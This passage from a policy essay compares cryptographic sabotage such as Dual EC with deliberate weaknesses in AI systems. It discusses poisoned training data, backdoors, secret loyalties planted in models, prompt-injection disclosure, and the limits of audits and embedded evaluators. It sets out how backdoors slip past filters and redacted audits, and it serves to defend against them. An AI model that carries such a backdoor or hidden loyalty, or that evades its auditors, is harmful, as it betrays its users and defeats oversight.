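Repeating the training exactly would still prove only that the recorded data produced the model. If the data contained poisoned examples, the repeat would produce the same backdoor. Filters help less than their accuracy suggests, because an attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to get past a filter that catches 99.9% of them only has to write 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that this is only about 0.0003% of the text used to train a very large model. They suggest occasionally slipping known bad examples into the data.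 If the filters miss them, an insider may have tampered with the filters.

Requiring a second person's approval would make sabotage harder for a lone insider. In the XZ Utils case, a single account could publish new versions. But an approval rule would not have stopped Dual EC, which many people at NIST and two other standards bodies approved. Records also do little to deter a saboteur if outsiders cannot demand them. Kelsey had the damaging email about Dual EC's point Q in 2004, but the public saw it only after a leak and freedom-of-information requests.

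### NIST's reforms after 2013

In July 2014 NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended changes to how the institute writes cryptographic standards. According to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014), the committee adopted its report unanimously. It wanted NIST to restructure its relationship with the NSA and to hire more cryptographers, so that the institute would know when to reject the agency's advice.

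NIST (2015) accepted much of this. It promised to publish all comments on its draft standards, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It also promised to explain its choices, review each standard regularly, and hold open competitions where experts had not settled on an approach. It put an extra $6 million into cryptography and began revising its memorandum of understanding with the NSA. It proposed withdrawing six old standards, including the one for the Clipper chip, which had been obsolete for almost two decades.

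The reforms had limits. Outsiders can appeal by arguing that NIST broke its own procedures, but not by arguing that a standard is weak. NIST is still legally required to consult the NSA. A House committee voted in May 2014 to remove that requirement, but the bill never became law. The committee of advisers had also asked for new elliptic curves produced through a public process. NIST kept the old ones, saying it knew of no attacks on them, and in 2023 added alternatives that outside cryptographers had designed. Researchers have since traced the old curves' seeds to an ordinary random number generator, which makes the decision to keep them look more reasonable.

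The biggest test of the new approach was NIST's competition for encryption that could withstand quantum computers, which began in 2016 and produced its first standards in 2024. Cryptographers around the world tried to break the candidates, and in 2022 they broke two that had reached the later rounds, one of them in about an hour on a single processor core. But the promise of openness did not satisfy everyone. Daniel Bernstein sued NIST the same year for records of the NSA's part in the competition.

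These rules would probably have kept Dual EC out of the NIST standard. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, so it would have done badly in a competition, and the NSA would have had to defend its secret points in public. But NIST's rules don't bind ISO, which adopted Dual EC separately, or RSA, which made it a default before NIST had approved it.

ISO's members have since become more wary. In 2018 they declined to add Simon and Speck, two ciphers designed by the NSA, to a standard for small devices. Experts from several countries, including American allies, had complained that the agency would not fully explain its design choices. Nobody had found a backdoor, but the delegates treated the missing explanation as reason enough to refuse, as NIST had failed to do with Dual EC.

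### Laws against ordered weaknesses

The clearest ruling so far against a government order to weaken security is *Podchasov v. Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in February 2024. In 2017 Russia's security service, the FSB, ordered the messaging company Telegram to provide the means to decrypt the messages of six people suspected of terrorism. Telegram answered that it could not do this for end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, who was not one of the six, complained that the order threatened his privacy. The court ruled that the demand was disproportionate because it would affect all users, including people who posed no threat.

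Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022 and no longer carries out the court's judgments. The ruling matters more in countries that are still parties, including Britain, whose judges must take it into account when they consider Apple's notice. By the same reasoning, it would be hard for a government to justify ordering a developer to make an AI agent easier to hijack, since every user would be exposed. An order to send one suspect a modified assistant might be lawful if it didn't affect anyone else's.

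A 2018 Australian law sets a similar limit. The government can order a company to build a new way of helping investigators, but cannot order it to introduce a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. A company that objects can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge. Critics doubt that engineers can always confine a weakness to one target.

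American law is less settled. In February 2016, while Apple and the FBI were fighting over the San Bernardino phone, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused to order Apple to unlock an iPhone in a drug case. He held that the All Writs Act did not give courts a power that Congress had considered but never granted. His decision does not bind other courts.

Congress has come close to a partial ban. In June 2014 the House of Representatives voted 293 to 123 to stop the NSA and the CIA from spending money to "mandate or request" product changes that would help them spy on users. The measure exempted wiretap capabilities under CALEA. The House approved a similar measure in 2015, but neither measure was included in the final spending law, and in 2016 the House voted it down.

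The word "request" matters because nobody ordered RSA to use Dual EC. The NSA reportedly paid the company to use it. A ban on mandates alone would not have covered that deal, and even the broader wording might not have, because the agency could have said it was recommending a good random number generator, and an outsider would have had to prove otherwise.

A ban on deliberate weakening is also hard to enforce if nobody may disclose an order to weaken a system. The United States already limits some gag orders. The FBI can demand certain customer records with a national security letter, which usually comes with a gag. Since 2015, the FBI has had to review each gag after three years and when the investigation closes, to decide whether it is still needed. A recipient can also make the government justify the gag in court, and companies may publish, in broad ranges, how many letters they receive.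 The recipient of a British technical capability notice, by contrast, must keep it secret until the home secretary permits disclosure.

Officials object that confirming a notice would tell criminals which services to avoid. That is a fair reason to conceal an order against one suspect during the investigation, but a weaker reason to conceal a permanent change to a product, because the change also affects innocent customers who might want to choose another service.

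### The President's Review Group

After the Snowden leaks, President Obama appointed the five-member President's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies, which included Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA. In December 2013 the group recommended that the government support encryption standards and not "subvert, undermine, weaken, or make vulnerable" generally available commercial software.

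The group also wrote that it knew of no government-made flaw in such software that exposed users to criminal hackers or foreign governments. That statement does not cover a backdoor that only the NSA could open, which Dual EC appeared to be.

Obama did not adopt the ban in the surveillance reforms he announced the following month. Had the ban been policy in 2004, it would clearly have forbidden a backdoor in Dual EC, but it might not have prevented one. The NSA would have applied the ban to itself in secret, and could have reasoned that a backdoor only it could use did not make anybody vulnerable.

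The group wanted the government to get most zero-days fixed quickly. It would have let agencies briefly use one to collect important intelligence, after senior officials from all the relevant departments had reviewed the case. The equities process that the White House later described has a similar presumption in favor of getting flaws fixed, but does not emphasize brief use.

The group also proposed moving the NSA's defensive arm into a separate agency. Instead, the NSA merged its offensive and defensive branches in 2016. Its leaders argued that people who break into foreign networks know best how attackers work, and that dividing a small pool of experts would weaken both missions. In 2019 the agency gave defence its own directorate again but kept it in-house.

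Germany has separated information security from foreign intelligence. Its Federal Office for Information Security grew out of the foreign intelligence service's cipher department and became an independent agency in 1991. The office can still learn from spies, and companies have less reason to fear that it will exploit what they report. But some conflict of interest remains, because the office answers to the interior ministry, which also oversees the federal police. If an agency with no foreign intelligence mission had advised NIST, it would have had little reason to insist on secret points for Dual EC.

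### Disclosure by default

Presidents set the American equities process, so they can also weaken it. In 2016 Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House officials, proposed moving its secretariat from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security and barring agencies from signing contracts that keep purchased flaws out of review. In May 2017, days after the WannaCry attack, senators and representatives from both parties introduced the PATCH Act, which would have written the review board into law and made Homeland Security its chair, but the bill did not pass.

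Intelligence services mainly object that under stricter rules they would lose access while rivals kept theirs. When Michael Daniel explained the process in 2014, he warned that disclosing a flaw can mean giving up intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack. Critics reply that few flaws are irreplaceable, and that the public cannot judge the tradeoff when it never learns what agencies achieved by keeping flaws secret. A statute could allow for exceptional cases by letting the board keep a flaw secret for a fixed period, after which the agency would have to disclose it or argue its case again.

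For flaws in AI agents, that period could be short. An agency that reports a particular prompt injection gives up access that might not have lasted beyond the current model anyway, and the developer can use the report to train the next model. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a central body that would pass such reports to every developer whose products might share the flaw. The law would have to ban offensive use of the reports, or companies and researchers would have good reason not to send them.

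None of these proposals would have caught Dual EC unless it also covered flaws that an agency creates or pays for.

### Pressure to fix known weaknesses

Dual EC also became a case of neglect when NIST learned of the possible backdoor and kept the generator anyway. A rule requiring NIST to withdraw any standard with unexplained constants would have removed the generator much sooner, even without proof of sabotage.

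A government can do the most about insecure AI agents as a customer. It could refuse to buy agents that fail an independent hijacking test, and publish the results so that other buyers could do the same. No agent resists every prompt injection, so the threshold should depend on what the best current products achieve. Diana Kelley, a security executive at Noma Security quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), wants clear risk thresholds, incident reports and real consequences for unacceptable risks. Without them, Kelley warns, a voluntary review "could look reassuring without materially reducing risk". According to the article, companies began to take vulnerability disclosure seriously only once customers, insurers and auditors expected it.

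From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will forbid manufacturers to sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Read literally, the rule might ban every AI agent, so regulators will have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Published thresholds also make neglect easier to prove. If a government set a limit for its own agents and then exempted the products it sold abroad, the difference would be on record.

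### Auditors outside the executive branch

Someone has to check whether developers and agencies follow such rules. In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that no suitable institution checks AI models for secret loyalties. The official bodies able to examine advanced models, such as CAISI and the NSA, all belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for a loyalty to China or an AI company, but no reason to look for a loyalty to the president or their own agency.

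The executive branch also has leverage over developers, because it awards them contracts, controls export licences for chips and enforces competition law. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, another version of the essay, points out that officials would not have to ask for anything. A company that depends on an evaluator's approval can guess what the evaluator would like and train its model accordingly. Congress is exposed too, since its staff use the same commercial models to summarise bills and draft memos.

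The essay proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress. One version suggests the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, and the other suggests a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. The evaluator would test both the government's models and commercial ones, and publish what it could. Independent researchers could start testing the commercial models immediately.

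Dillingham and colleagues establish a conflict of interest but give no example of an administration asking for a secret loyalty. Their main precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case over it without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. A congressional evaluator would itself answer to politicians, and would need the executive branch's cooperation to examine classified systems.

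They also expect some developers to welcome outside audits, because a company could refuse an improper request by saying that the auditors would catch it. This would be partly a bluff, since audits miss many backdoors, but it might still work because an official who pressed the request would risk a scandal.

### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's four recommendations

Banerjee and Aarne want the executive branch to do more. They first recommend a programme of practice attacks, in which intelligence agencies would try to break into AI companies' infrastructure and private security firms would try to poison test models. The precedent is a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team, using only publicly available tools, exposed serious weaknesses in American military networks. One or two companies would volunteer at first, and by the third year the exercises could become compulsory for leading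 developers with large federal contracts.

The second recommendation is a set of voluntary NIST standards with three levels of protection:

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Budget of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10 professionals, such as a criminal group | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | About 100 people, such as many state-sponsored groups | Up to $10 million |
| 3 | About 1,000 people over several years, from the most capable states | Up to about $1 billion |

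One year's budget request included $254.9 million for the NSA's project to weaken commercial products, about 25 times the second level's limit. The comparison is rough because the money covered many operations, but an agency of that kind could clearly afford attacks at the third level. Banerjee and Aarne concede that defences at that level still need research.

Third, Homeland Security would run a centre where developers, data centre operators and security agencies exchange warnings about attacks. Companies that share details of poisoned data would need legal protection, because competition law may not clearly allow such sharing. Fourth, government research agencies would start three programmes, on detecting hidden behaviour, securing AI infrastructure and getting useful work out of models that nobody fully trusts.

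These are sensible defences against a foreign intelligence service or a corrupt employee, but they would do much less about a backdoor that the US government wanted. The intelligence agencies would learn how to break into each developer's systems, the results would be classified, and the NSA would have a seat in the warning centre. The programme would be safer if Congress barred agencies from using what they learned to attack the companies' products and someone outside the executive branch could check that they complied.

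### Who appoints, who redacts and who publishes

AI companies have begun to let in auditors they choose themselves. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was getting access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

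According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it withheld information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

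OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their work is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people spending four months studying whether models undermine attempts to control them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

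Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier promised "employee level" access, but researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). By early December the parties disagreed about what scope they had agreed on. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

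The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI, will probably lead companies to use more auditors. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Each company is to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor and a board committee that oversees the rest. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

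| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | Anthropic | OpenAI | Each company |
| Who can redact | Anthropic, though METR can say so | OpenAI, though Apollo can explain the limits on its work | No public rule |
| Who publishes | METR | The assessors, after any delay OpenAI requests | No public duty to publish; they report to a board committee |

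The audited company chooses the auditor in every case. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors get their powers from the law, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, some of which METR itself disclosed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is more favourable about OpenAI's programme. He welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the terms plausibly satisfy the accord, though not Altman's promise.

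All this access could help expose a planted weakness, but the auditors mostly study whether models misbehave on their own and how dangerous the models' abilities are. Under the accord, as quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the external auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". A backdoor that the company had agreed to would pass that test.

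Redaction could also hide a secret government request. If METR came across one, Anthropic could remove it from METR's report as non-public information. METR could report that something was missing, but readers could not tell whether it was a government request or one of the commercial secrets that Anthropic already withholds. One remedy would be to let auditors show the full text to a congressional committee or a judge with the necessary clearance.

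The accord would do little to stop an intelligence agency that wanted a weakness in an AI system. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed on the deadlines with the companies.

### National-security exemptions

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exemption is fairly narrow, because a model sold to both the public and an army remains covered. The act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attacks, secure them and report serious incidents. A backdoor in a commercial assistant might therefore violate the act even if a spy agency had asked for it. The act would not apply to a special version made only for that agency's national security work, even if that version contained a secret loyalty.

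The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, but in 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that EU law still applies when a government makes telecoms companies hand over data for national security. Lawyers could use the same argument against an order to weaken an AI product, but a court would have to settle the point in a new case.

In the United States, NIST's standards do not bind national security systems, for which the NSA has its own. The government's early access to new models is partly secret. In September 2026, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump to release the framework for reviewing these models. Officials have some reason to hide the tests, because developers could train models to pass them and adversaries could learn what worries the NSA. But the government could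 publish the rules on what the NSA may do with its access without revealing the tests or the agency's concerns.

Congress would have to act to make the reviews compulsory. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told SecureWorld that a voluntary scheme was "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress".

### Whistleblowers

Much of what the public knows about the NSA's work on commercial products comes from documents that Edward Snowden leaked illegally. A lawful way to report such work would be better for both the public and the agencies, because a whistleblower could report one programme without taking thousands of unrelated documents.

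American intelligence employees can take classified concerns to an inspector general and, through a set procedure, to the congressional intelligence committees. In 2013 the rules against retaliation did not properly cover contractors such as Snowden, and Congress extended them in 2018. This process still depends on inspectors general being independent, but a president can dismiss them. Trump removed more than a dozen from various departments in January 2025.

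People at AI companies have newer protections. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches, but it leaves national rules on classified information in place. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects safety staff at large developers who report a catastrophic risk. Such a risk is roughly one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, so the law might not cover reports of a backdoor for quiet espionage. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill that would protect AI workers who report lawbreaking or a substantial danger to public safety or national security.

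Whistleblower rules might not have exposed Dual EC, because RSA's technical staff apparently played no part in the payment deal and may not have known there was anything to report. Such rules work best alongside a requirement that several engineers approve each change, because more people then know enough to report a problem.

### A secret request to a willing developer

The largest remaining gap is that a company could voluntarily agree to a government request to weaken its system. Suppose an American agency asked a developer to leave one narrow weakness in its AI agent, and the developer agreed. A court would have no order to strike down. The equities process would not clearly apply, because the agency had not discovered the flaw. The company would hold the only training records and could redact its auditors' reports, and the few employees who knew might be bound by secrecy agreements.

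Congress could help prevent deliberate weakening by forbidding agencies to request or pay for weaknesses in commercial AI products, and by giving an outside auditor the right to see every agreement between an intelligence agency and a developer. The agencies would object that they have legitimate contracts with these companies and that each extra reader is a security risk. Limiting access to a few auditors with security clearances could reduce that risk.

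American law would not reach a Chinese developer that had made a similar deal with its own government. Buyers can partly protect themselves without knowing about either deal. Banerjee and Aarne suggest using models from several developers and having them check each other's work, so that a saboteur would have to compromise more than one company. This protection is weaker if the models were trained on the same poisoned data or if all the developers answer to the same government.
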